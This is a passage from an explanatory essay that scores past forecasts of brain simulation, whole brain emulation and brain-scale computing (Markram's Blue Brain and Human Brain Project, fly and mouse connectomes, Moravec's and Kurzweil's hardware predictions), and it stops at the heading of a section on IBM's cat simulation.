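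The forecast that computers would have human-like intellect and emotion by about 2017 did not come true. AI has since become very good at several of the tasks on Kawato's list, especially language, but largely without the knowledge of brain mechanisms that Creating the Brain was supposed to provide.

### Markram's ten-year promise

Markram founded the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne in 2005, starting with a small piece of rat cortex, the brain's outer layer. The film-maker Noah Hutton heard Markram's ten-year promise of 2009 shortly after leaving college and spent the next decade making a documentary about the project. Hutton recalls in Scientific American's *The Fading Dream of the Computer Brain* that Markram said a full simulation would "have a consciousness" and "would speak languages", which made it fairly clear what would count as success.

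About three years into the filming, Blue Brain had impressive animations of simulated rat tissue but had made little progress towards a human brain. Its researchers soon began talking about a larger project that would provide the resources they needed. On 28 January 2013 the European Commission chose that project, the Human Brain Project, as one of its two new "flagship" programmes. Medical Xpress (2013) described a ten-year collaboration of more than 80 institutions, at an estimated cost of €1.19 billion, that would "reconstruct the brain, piece by piece" in supercomputer models.

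Markram, the project's first director, said it would be able to simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. His prediction moved the deadline from 2019 to 2023 before the first date had passed.

The flagship programme that funded the Human Brain Project supported information technology, which shaped the project's proposal. In *How Blue is the Sky?* (2021), the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac, who was both a member and a critic of the project, describes how Markram and a physicist colleague gave computing a larger role in the final stage of the competition. He thinks this helped make other neuroscientists lose trust in the project, which they saw moving away from the scientific questions that had interested them.

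The dispute became public in 2014, when the three-person executive committee, which included Markram, cut much of the research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce abilities such as perception and memory. A network of 18 laboratories left the project. More than 150 scientists signed an open letter that called the project badly managed and partly off course and asked the Commission to reconsider the project's purpose, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. The letter later gathered more than 800 signatures. In Markram's view, some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

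A mediator, Wolfgang Marquardt, led an independent committee that looked into the complaints. It recommended that the project state its scientific goals more precisely and bring cognitive neuroscience back into its core. In February 2015 the board of directors voted to replace the executive committee with a larger one, which ended Markram's control.

By then the project's aims were already changing. Frégnac says it had begun to emphasise computing infrastructure during its start-up phase. In 2016 it launched six platforms for work such as brain simulation, data analysis and robotics. In its last three years it combined much of its technology into EBRAINS, a shared collection of brain data and software. The Human Brain Project closed in September 2023 without having simulated a human brain. It had received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU.

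The 2014 dispute can't be the main reason for that. Blue Brain was a separate project with its own Swiss funding, and Markram continued to lead it using much the same method. It spent its later years on parts of the rat and mouse brain and ended in December 2024, when the non-profit Open Brain Institute took over the work. More money might have sped it up, but it never started on a human brain, even without a hostile committee or a change of aims.

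### How Blue Brain built a piece of rat cortex

Blue Brain's best-known model, published in 2015, represents about a third of a cubic millimetre of cortex from a young rat, with roughly 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team had measured only a small fraction of these directly, so much of the project's effort went into writing programs to predict the rest.

The team recorded electrical signals from neurons in thin slices of rat brain, injected the cells with dye, and traced their branches under a microscope. It sorted the neurons into 55 types by shape and layer, or 207 when it also considered electrical behaviour. The programs then placed virtual neurons of each type in the right layers, connected them, and calculated how their voltages changed from moment to moment.

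| Part of the model | What researchers measured | What the programs filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes of neurons | Branches of about a thousand real cells | Copies with small random changes, to make up all 31,000 |
| Electrical behaviour | Responses of sample cells to injected current | Amounts of each ion channel, adjusted until a model cell fired like a real one |
| Wiring | Typical density of contact points on branches, and synapses per connection for some pairs of cell types | The location of every synapse |
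| Strength of synapses | Signals between some pairs of connected cells | Values for the many pairs of types that nobody had recorded |

Ion channels are pores that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane and so shape its electrical signals. A neuron has many kinds, and the team couldn't count them all directly, so it searched for amounts of each that made the model cell behave like the real one.

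The program used a bolder rule for wiring. It looked for places where a branch that sends signals came close to one that receives them, and treated each as a possible synapse. It then removed most candidates until the numbers matched the measurements. Markram had been trained to think that neurons attract one another chemically, but came to believe that chance encounters between branches explain most connections. In Mackenzie's *The Markram Interviews Part Three*, Markram calls them "statistical accidents".

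The finished model reproduced several experimental results without being adjusted separately for each one. Like real cortex, it contained some neurons that fired along with the cells around them and others that fired more independently. The simulated tissue could also change from synchronised bursts to irregular firing when the team lowered the level of calcium, which affects the release of chemicals at synapses.

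This was good evidence that the team could combine scattered measurements into a model that behaved somewhat like brain tissue, but weaker evidence that all the detail mattered. Frégnac points out that much simpler large-scale models had already produced sparse firing and travelling waves of activity, two behaviours that Blue Brain found encouraging. In a 2015 commentary that Frégnac discusses, Christof Koch and Michael Buice found that much of the fine detail was probably irrelevant to some of the model's main predictions. Some of the settings that controlled the network's excitability came from simple formulas for how synapses release their chemicals, rather than from the elaborate wiring.

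Koch and Buice suggested an imitation game, modelled on the Turing test, in which an expert tries to tell recordings of real tissue from recordings of the simulation. In their view, modellers should add a biological mechanism only if leaving it out changes something the expert can detect. Frégnac accepts the idea but notes that the result depends on which data the expert sees. A neuron may be silent because nothing is stimulating it or because other neurons are inhibiting it, and a record of when it fires looks the same in both cases.

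### What a human version lacked

A human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons as the 2015 model. Computing power was an obstacle, but probably not the worst one. Markram estimated in 2020 that a model of a human brain would need a computer about a thousand times as powerful as Blue Brain's, which was not the largest at the time. IBM had already run models with as many synapses as a human brain, though they were much cruder.

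The wiring was a harder problem. Blue Brain had limited data on which regions of the mouse neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, send fibres to which others. It worked out rules from that data and used them to predict 88 billion synapses among roughly 11 million neurons. Human data is much scarcer, as Markram acknowledged. Researchers have since mapped the real wiring of a whole fly brain and of pieces of mammalian cortex, but nobody has mapped the wiring of an entire human brain. Statistical rules also describe only typical wiring. If a person's memories depend on exactly which of their neurons connect, a brain wired from accurate averages still wouldn't contain them.

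The project also needed data on the cells' properties, including the amounts and behaviour of their ion channels. Blue Brain took six years to measure just one large family of channels. Living human brain tissue is hard to get because it usually comes from patients who need brain surgery, so neuroscientists can't repeat the rat experiments throughout a human brain. The rat measurements are limited too. Frégnac notes that they came largely from slices at room temperature, which had lost their connections with the rest of the animal.

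The 2015 model couldn't learn either. Its synapses could briefly become weaker or stronger, as real ones do, but it had no rule for the lasting changes that store what an animal learns. A simulated human brain would need such rules to learn a language, unless someone could copy the connections of a person who already spoke one. Kawato's theory describes how one part of the brain might learn to control movement, but neuroscientists had no comparable, widely accepted account for the whole human cortex.

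Finally, nobody had settled how to tell whether the simulation was right. After Hutton had seen Blue Brain's animations, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung asked him how anyone would have known the activity was wrong if it had looked different. Hutton couldn't answer. A younger Blue Brain researcher later admitted the same difficulty with the natural variability of brain activity, saying that "we can never know" which kind is right.

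Blue Brain compared individual cells and small circuits with experiments. But these tests become less useful as the model grows, because recordings from a rat slice can't show whether a simulated person is remembering something. Kawato tried to avoid this problem by giving theories of the brain a robot body and a task. A robot that juggles doesn't prove that people juggle the same way, but it will drop the balls if the program doesn't work. The 2015 simulated cortex had no body or task, so it couldn't be tested this way. The laboratories that studied perception and memory might have helped design better tests, which made their departure from the Human Brain Project in 2014 more damaging.

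### Markram's explanation and the critics' case

In 2020, the interviewer Ruairi Mackenzie asked Markram whether he had failed. Markram replied that the complete digital brain was unfinished but that Blue Brain had passed most of the important milestones. He had expected neuroscientists to begin sharing large amounts of data in standard formats, and had hoped they would join a collective effort to build the brain, but neither had happened on the scale he wanted.

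He also said that his public remarks in 2009 were "vision statements", while the grant proposals contained specific milestones that independent scientists reviewed. He blamed the media for much of the hype.

Blue Brain deserves credit for reaching real milestones, including automatic methods for modelling neurons, an atlas of all the cells in the mouse brain, and a way of growing realistic cell shapes by computer. But Markram himself made the ten-year claim on stage, and he made a similar claim about the Human Brain Project. He did not meet the ten-year deadline, regardless of the terms of the grants.

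A lack of shared data is a more persuasive explanation, but only a partial one. Shared data would have saved Blue Brain years of work. However, it couldn't have included human measurements that nobody had made, and the team still wouldn't have known which kinds of learning to put in the model.

Markram defended ambitious deadlines because they make scientists work out what a project would require. Setting dates this way may be good for research, but a date chosen to motivate people is not an estimate of when they will finish. Frégnac thought the ten-year timeline gave the project a false urgency. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge who wasn't involved, doubted that the Human Brain Project would have won its money without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". Funding competitions of this kind therefore favor the forecasters who promise the most.

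The critics also thought the Human Brain Project lacked good questions. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris, said it had no list of reasonable priorities and that its goal was basically "to understand the brain". Fred Wolf, a physicist who signed the letter and left the project, expected ten years of work to produce a conceptual breakthrough but saw none. Frégnac said he could see only "bits of the brain".

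John Ngai, who directs a large American programme to develop tools for studying the brain, thinks there is a place for collecting data without a hypothesis, especially when scientists are unsure what steps will lead to a major goal. This is reasonable, but it doesn't support the project Markram announced, because researchers who don't yet know the steps have little basis for saying they will finish in ten years.

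By 2020 Markram's forecast was much more modest. He expected a first draft of the whole mouse brain between 2024 and 2028, so that forecast is not yet due. Blue Brain's roadmap didn't include the human brain.

### What the Human Brain Project produced

The project's scientists published thousands of papers and built a detailed three-dimensional atlas of the human brain. They used donated brains to map around 200 regions, allowing for differences between individuals. They also found six previously unknown areas in the front of the brain that contribute to abilities such as memory and language. Researchers can combine the atlas with maps of where genes are active, and one group did this to link changes in gene activity in depression to changes in part of the frontal cortex.

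The project also built a model of a region of the hippocampus, which is important for memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. It helped develop brain implants for blind people and computer hardware inspired by neurons. EBRAINS may prove more useful than any of these, because scientists outside the project can use its data and software. Its future was uncertain when the project closed because the Commission had rejected an application for €38 million to keep it going. The Commission invited the team to reapply, and the second application succeeded.

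The most direct medical use came from much simpler models than the one Markram had promised. Some people with epilepsy need surgery to remove the tissue where their seizures begin, but surgeons can have trouble finding it. Viktor Jirsa and colleagues in Marseille use scans of a patient's brain to build a personal model in which a few equations describe the average activity of each region. They simulate seizures in the model to see where the real ones might start. In 2019 they began a trial to test whether this makes surgery more successful, and recruited 356 patients at 11 French hospitals. The model leaves out nearly all the cellular detail that Blue Brain spent years reconstructing. Unlike the human brain simulation, it can be judged by whether the patient's seizures stop.

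## How close are today's brain models to a working copy?

Jirsa's epilepsy models are useful partly because they leave out so much. Whole brain emulation instead aims to keep every detail that affects how one particular brain behaves. The best-known plan for this is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Nobody has yet completed the plan for any animal, even a worm with about 300 neurons.

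### The steps of an emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom describe a process that amounts to five steps:

1. *Scan.* Technicians preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each one, usually with an electron microscope. The finest branches of neurons are about 50 nanometres wide, so most people at the workshop thought the images should show details of about 5 nanometres.
2. *Map.* Software lines up the images, traces each neuron through them and marks the synapses. People then correct the software's mistakes, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome.
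3. *Assign properties.* Each neuron and synapse in the model needs numbers that describe, for example, how easily the cell fires and how strongly it excites or inhibits its neighbours. Electron microscope images reveal little of this.
4. *Run.* A computer works out the activity of every cell from moment to moment, while a simulated body supplies sensations and carries out movements.
5. *Test.* Researchers compare the emulation with the original animal. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned.

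Emulation requires a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours, but nobody has to understand how the brain produces thought. Emulation can work only if details below some level don't matter, so that a simple rule can replace, say, the full chemistry of a synapse. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that the right level was somewhere between modelling neurons as simply firing or staying silent and modelling the concentrations of chemicals inside each cell. Zanichelli and colleagues still list this as unresolved.

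### The dates in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a $1 million computer could run a human brain in real time, assuming computers kept improving at their past rates. They gave two dates for each level of detail, one based on the trend for supercomputers and the other on the slower trend for ordinary machines. For a network of simple firing neurons, the dates were 2019 and 2042. For a model of the electrical activity within each cell, they were 2033 and 2068, or 2022 and 2049 with a budget of $1 billion. For a simulation of individual molecules, they were 2111 and 2201.

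*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* concluded that if an electrical model of the brain is detailed enough, it should be possible to emulate a human brain before mid-century, and the brains of simple mammals one or two decades earlier.

These are the earliest possible dates, based only on the cost of computing. Sandberg and Bostrom found it much harder to forecast other parts of the work, such as inferring a cell's properties from its image, because few researchers were working on them. They still expected computing power and money for scanning to be the main obstacles. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, who also co-wrote the 2025 report with Zanichelli, argues instead that the main difficulty is getting the data to set each neuron's properties. Schons says 1980s hardware could already simulate about 2,000 simple neurons on a single chip.

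Sandberg and Bostrom also thought that emulation had a clearer goal than AI, which would make progress easier to measure. They were probably right about measurement, but AI has advanced much faster than emulation.

### What models of small brains get right

The table summarises how far researchers have got with five species, mostly using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Nervous system | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | What models reproduce |
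|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | All of it | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, proofreading under way | Holding position in moving water |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All of it | Many responses in feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | Some activity in small regions |
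| Human | 86 billion | About a millionth of the brain | No individual's behaviour |

Researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work. Their map had about 5,000 chemical synapses and combined parts of five animals. Emulating the worm is still difficult, partly because its neurons also communicate outside the mapped connections. In one experiment, researchers activated individual neurons with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes the wiring didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they don't touch. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included these signalling chemicals.

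BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, shows how much builders still have to assume. It represents 136 of the worm's neurons in detail and links them to a simulated body, which wriggles realistically up a chemical gradient. Its builders checked five neurons against electrical recordings and used those results to set the properties of similar cells. They set the strength of the synapses by searching for values that reproduced recorded brain activity, not by measuring it directly.

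Another group ignored the biology and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending that to roughly two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, if accuracy kept improving at the same rate.

Schons thinks it unfair that critics often cite the worm as proof that a connectome is of little use, because the worm is unusually hard to record. Its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, so researchers have recorded at most about half its neurons, and only in immobilised worms.

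The fruit fly gives more reason for optimism. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the complete wiring of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Proofreading took about 33 person-years. A team led by Philip Shiu then turned the map into a very simple model, in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total gets high enough. Every synapse had the same basic strength, which the team set only once, choosing a value that made a feeding neuron respond strongly when the model's sugar-sensing neurons fired.

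Shiu's team used the model to predict which neurons would respond to a taste or a touch, and what silencing or activating particular cells would do. Experiments on real flies agreed with 91% of its 164 predictions. The wiring therefore carries a lot of information about what these circuits do. But the predictions mainly concerned feeding and grooming, which neuroscientists already knew well. Unlike a real fly's brain, the model also didn't learn, and its neurons were silent until something stimulated them.

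In September 2026 researchers published a larger map, which covers a male fly's entire central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the biggest so far by number of neurons. Unlike the FlyWire map, it includes the nerve cord, which turns the brain's commands into movements.

### Did a company upload a fly?

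In March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the startup Eon Systems, posted, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". A video showed a virtual fly walking towards slices of banana, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that nobody had previously linked a complete fly brain emulation to a body and produced several behaviours.

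The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It describes an "integration effort" that joined Shiu's brain model and an existing model of the visual system to a virtual body that other researchers had built. Shiu was also on Eon's team. Every 15 milliseconds the program does the following:

1. An event such as sugar touching a leg activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
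2. The activity spreads through the simulated brain.
3. The program reads a few neurons that normally carry commands to the body. A fly has more than 1,000 of these.
4. Separate software turns their activity into movement, which changes what the fly senses next.

The wiring and the body's shape came from measurements of real flies. But the team chose by hand how strongly an event would stimulate the brain, and how much a command neuron's activity would change the simulated fly's speed or direction. The model had no nerve cord, and separate software that had already learned to imitate a walking fly coordinated the legs. Eon Systems also calls the visual activity in the video "somewhat 'decorative'" because it had little effect on behaviour.

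Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could have produced much the same video by telling the body to groom when it detected dust, feed when it detected sugar and walk otherwise. This is a strong objection to treating the video as evidence, but it doesn't show that the brain model was useless, since Shiu's team had already tested the model's feeding and grooming circuits without a body. Andregg told The Verge that uploading has different levels, but Preserving Hope points out that by this definition Shiu's model was a partial upload before Eon used it.

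Scientists at the University of Washington responded with a deliberately absurd experiment, *The digital sphinx*. They connected a network based on the worm's wiring to a fly's virtual body and trained the software between them by rewarding fly-like movement. Although worms have no legs, the body learned to walk.

A lifelike walk is therefore poor evidence that the right brain is in control. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* pointed out weaknesses in the experiment. The scientists suggested that a randomly connected network would have done just as well, but hadn't tried one. One reviewer also noted that a worm's neurons can produce rhythms, which might have helped with walking. The experiment also didn't copy Eon's system, so it couldn't show exactly how much Eon's brain model had contributed.

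### Mouse cortex and human-scale simulations

In 2025 a large American collaboration published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. According to Princeton University (2025), the map contains more than half a billion connections. Researchers had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the same mouse watched short video clips, so they could compare each neuron's activity with its connections. But software had detected most of the connections, and by January 2025 people had proofread the outgoing fibres of only about 1,700 of the block's roughly 120,000 neurons.

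Computer simulations can be much larger than these maps. In November 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese collaborators announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Nobody had mapped all those synapses in a real mouse, so the team generated the detailed wiring from more limited data.

At about the same time, researchers at the Jülich research centre in Germany showed that a network of about 20 billion simplified neurons, roughly as many as the human cortex has, should fit on JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer. They did not test whether the network could do what a human cortex does.

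Researchers at Fudan University in China had already run a larger simulation in 2024, with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, the chips that also run most AI. Schons calls it the closest thing yet to a true model of the human brain. It ran at 1/120 of the speed of a real brain. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

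### Why the right number of neurons isn't enough

The size of a brain simulation determines how much arithmetic the computer must do, but its abilities depend on which neurons connect, how strongly, and how those connections change with experience. Similarly, a language model has as many adjustable numbers before training as after, but it produces gibberish until it is trained.

A model of the fly's visual system shows how much the details of wiring and synapses matter. A team led by Janne Lappalainen simulated about 45,000 neurons using measured wiring, and adjusted their remaining properties until the network could detect movement in film clips. The model then reproduced several known features of a real fly's visual neurons. When the team disrupted the wiring or changed which synapses excite and which inhibit, the model performed much worse and its neurons no longer functioned correctly.

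As with Blue Brain's rat cortex, a match with recordings doesn't prove that a model works as the brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to also stimulate or silence particular cells and see whether the model responds like the animal. Shiu's model has passed some tests of this kind, but no one has run a comparable test on a complete human-scale model.

Most large simulations also share the rat model's other limits, with no detailed senses or body and little ability to learn.

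### Maps are getting cheaper, but recordings are lagging

Until recently, the cost of mapping looked like the biggest obstacle to emulating a mouse. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that producing a complete mouse connectome could take up to 17 years, with imaging costing $200–300 million and proofreading another $7–21 billion. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, calculates that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total cost.

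Schons now thinks $100 million and about five years might be enough, thanks to three advances. Researchers can swell brain tissue to about twenty times its normal size, which lets them use cheaper light microscopes. They can make neighbouring neurons produce different combinations of proteins, so that each shows up in its own colour. And AI has become much better at tracing neurons without human help.

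This is an estimate of what the methods could do, since nobody has used them on a whole mouse brain. Payne, who works at E11 Bio, the non-profit that developed the colour method, predicted in December 2024 that a mouse connectome could be ready within five years. The plan was to increase the volume about tenfold each year. In 2025 E11 Bio published a demonstration covering about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre. Four more years at the planned pace would bring the volume to 100 cubic millimetres, less than a quarter of a mouse brain.

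A human connectome is much further off. Schons's price for a mouse map works out to about $1.40 per neuron, and at that rate a human map would cost about $120 billion. In Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds*, the neuroscientist Viren Jain says that with current technology a human map might take billions of dollars and hundreds of years.

Even a cheap connectome would leave out most of the properties that step three requires. Researchers can scan a dead brain slowly, but they must record activity in a live one, and light doesn't travel far through living tissue. The largest mouse recordings cover about a million neurons, or just over 1% of the brain. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect coverage of mammals to remain limited for the foreseeable future.

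They therefore propose studying small animals to work out how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, then using those rules to fill in the properties of larger brains. Zebrafish larvae are good candidates because they are transparent. Google's researchers have released preliminary data that combines the activity and wiring of one larva's whole brain, which is the kind of evidence this approach needs. No one knows whether rules from a fish will work in a mouse.

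### Verdicts on copying and explaining the brain

| Forecast | Deadline | Verdict at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated human brain (Markram, 2009) | 2019 | Missed |
| A human brain simulated at the level of cells (Markram, for the Human Brain Project) | 2023 | Missed |
| The neural basis of emotion and of thought clarified (Japanese experts, 1992) | 2017 and 2018 | Too vague to score |
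| First draft of a whole mouse brain (Markram, 2020) | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Complete mouse connectome (Payne) | December 2029 | Not yet due |
| Emulation of a simple mammal possible (Sandberg and Bostrom) | About 2040 | Not yet due |
| Human emulation possible (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 2050 | Not yet due |
| First emulations of simple animals "within years" (Schons) | None given | Too vague to score |

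The forecasts of an explained brain are the hardest to judge, and even a successful emulation wouldn't necessarily settle them.

Of the forecasts not yet due, the one for a mouse connectome has the best support because the cost of producing one is falling, although Payne's deadline looks tight. The dates for brain emulation have much weaker support. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate immediately, and computers have been fast enough to run a worm's brain ever since. Nobody has yet emulated a worm, which is a good reason to doubt any date for emulating a mouse or human brain that is based mainly on the price of computers.

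## Did computers reach the brain's estimated computing power on time?

Since the 1970s, forecasters have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by estimating how many operations per second would match the brain, then working out when a computer that fast will be cheap. Computer speeds are easy to look up, but the brain's speed has to be guessed, and respectable guesses differ by a factor of ten thousand.

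### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do some of its work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, did the sum in three steps:

1. About a million fibres leave the retina. Each carries a signal about an edge or a movement in one small patch of the scene, roughly ten times a second.
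2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so it is worth about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The third step is the weakest. The same essay gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by number of neurons would multiply by only 1,000 and give 10¹². In 1988 Moravec had multiplied by 10,000, which gave 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. The second step is also questionable because it assumes that the retina does little besides detect edges and movement.

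Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. This is a weak check, because the computing power needed to play strong chess depends on the program. In 2009 a program running on a mobile phone won a strong tournament in Buenos Aires with a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's computing power.

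### Counting synapses

The other common method multiplies the number of synapses by the average number of signals each one receives per second, then by the operations a computer needs to handle one signal.

| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per second | Operations per signal | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| Middle | 10¹⁴ | 1 | 10 | 10¹⁵ |
| High | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ |
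| Kurzweil (1999) | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

A neuroscientist could defend any of the first three rows, because average firing rates are hard to measure across a whole brain and nobody knows how much of what happens at a synapse affects the brain's abilities. Most neurons reach Kurzweil's 200 signals per second only in short bursts, if at all, but his low figure for operations per signal partly offsets that high rate.

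Carlsmith used this method and three others. Those three were based on computer programs that do the same job as part of the brain, the physical limits on computing with the brain's energy supply, and how fast brain cells can communicate. The estimates from modelling the brain's mechanisms ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, and his preferred figure was 10¹⁵. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹.

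These figures are for doing what the brain does, which should take less computing power than simulating its neurons. Moravec said his estimate, at 1,000 instructions per neuron per second, was probably too low to simulate an actual neuron. In their roadmap for whole brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating the brain would take 10¹⁸ operations per second as a network of simple firing neurons, and 10²² if the simulation included the electrical activity inside each cell.

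The range matters less to a forecast than its size suggests, because computers have improved so quickly. If speed per dollar doubles every two years, a ten-thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by about 27 years. If it doubles every year, as Moravec thought it did in the late 1990s, the same error moves the date by about 13 years. An error in the growth rate can move the date just as much.

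### Moravec's dates and Kurzweil's

Moravec's first forecasts assumed funding that never came. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls estimating in the early 1970s that matching the brain would take 10¹² operations per second, when the computers available to AI researchers could do a million. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing machines were fast enough and the field only lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach 10¹² in about ten years. By the end of the decade, his estimate was twenty years, with the kind of effort that weapons laboratories received. An American weapons laboratory got a machine that fast in 1996 and used it to simulate nuclear weapons.

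The later forecasts relied on the falling price of ordinary computers. This table lists speeds in operations per second. For recent chips, it uses the manufacturers' peak figures for 32-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for graphics.

| Forecast | Deadline | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ for $10 million (Moravec, 1988) | 2009 | Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintoshes for about $6 million by 2004 | Met |
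| 10¹³ for $1,000 (Moravec, 1988) | 2030 | A $499 games console did 1.2 × 10¹³ in 2020 | Met |
| 10¹⁴ in a supercomputer (Moravec, 1998) | About 2008 | IBM's Blue Gene/L got there by 2005 | Met |
| 10¹⁴ for about $1,000 (Moravec, 1998) | 2029 | A $1,999 graphics card got there in 2025 | Met for speed, not yet due for memory |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ for $4,000 (Kurzweil, 1999) | 2019 | Affordable machines were several hundred times too slow | Missed |
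| 10¹⁶ in a supercomputer (Kurzweil, 2005) | 2010 | Japan's K computer got there in 2011 | Missed |
| 10¹⁶ for $1,000 (Kurzweil, 2005) | 2020 | Affordable machines were about 300 times too slow | Missed |

Moravec's 1998 forecast looks very accurate on speed. Inflation roughly halved the value of the dollar between 1998 and 2025, so the $1,999 card cost about what Moravec had in mind, although a buyer still needed a computer to put it in. But Moravec also wrote that a human-like machine would need 100 million megabytes of memory, one byte for each synapse, and the card has about 3,000 times less. He had noticed that memory and speed tended to grow together and expected this to continue, but in graphics chips memory lagged behind speed.

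For his first deadline, 2019, Kurzweil assumed a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 money, or about $6,000 by then. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares the forecast with an Apple iMac Pro and finds the computer about 1,000 times too slow. That comparison is a little harsh, because the same money spent on graphics cards would have fallen only about 400 times short. In The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), Kurzweil lowered the target to 10¹⁶, cut the price to $1,000 and said that, on the semiconductor industry's projections, computers would reach the target by around 2020. AI programs often use less precise numbers, which chips process much faster, but even at the lowest precision the 2025 card's advertised peak is only about a third of 10¹⁶.

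Most of the difference in accuracy between Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts comes from their estimates of the brain's computing power, since Kurzweil's were 100 to 200 times as high as Moravec's. Measured against Moravec's estimate, Kurzweil's 2020 date would have been off by only a few years.

### Would brain scans supply the software?

Kurzweil knew that speed wouldn't be enough. In the Edge interview *The Singularity*, he called the software the more controversial part, and expected engineers to design it largely by finding out how the brain works. He argued that brain scanners were roughly doubling in resolution every year, so researchers would soon see each region in enough detail to work out its method and program it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected researchers to understand in detail how every region of the human brain works within two decades, and to have effective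 software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s.

The first of those forecasts missed by a wide margin. Researchers have mapped about a millionth of the human brain at the level of synapses, and they still argue about how a worm's 300 neurons produce its behaviour. In 1999, The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* reported a related Kurzweil forecast, that scanners would have the resolution and speed to scan the entire human brain by 2020 to 2025. That forecast also missed, if the scan must be detailed enough to copy the brain's methods.

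The forecast of effective software models of human intelligence is too vague to score. Someone who counts language models could call it met, although they were built by training on enormous amounts of text rather than from brain scans. It would be a miss for someone who expects such a model to do nearly everything a person can do, or to work in a similar way.

Kurzweil's forecast of 2030 for reverse-engineering the human brain is not yet due, but neuroscientists would have to make extraordinary progress in the next four years to meet it. Gizmodo's *Reverse Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020* gave an earlier date, but Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) reports his clarification that he had said 2030, as in his earlier predictions.

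Nine volunteers rated 42% of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 at least weakly true. Armstrong reports in *Assessing Kurzweil* that a second group, recruited through a volunteering website, rated 30% at least weakly true and 57% at least weakly false.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for the same 1999 book's forecasts for 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, the volunteers rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The share rated at least weakly true fell from 42% for the ten-year forecasts to 24% for the twenty-year forecasts.

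The volunteers unanimously judged five statements false, all about lifelike virtual contact between people. The two they rated most accurate were that society would still have an underclass, and that people would use strong encryption while privacy remained a political problem. Neither needed much new technology. Two statements that were false in 2019, that most meetings and most lessons would take place remotely, came true temporarily in 2020, but because this was due to a pandemic, it gives little support to Kurzweil's model of technology.

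Kurzweil predicted software better than hardware. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that few people in 1999 would have believed his forecast that neural networks would be in wide use by 2019, yet they were.

### IBM's cat and its successor

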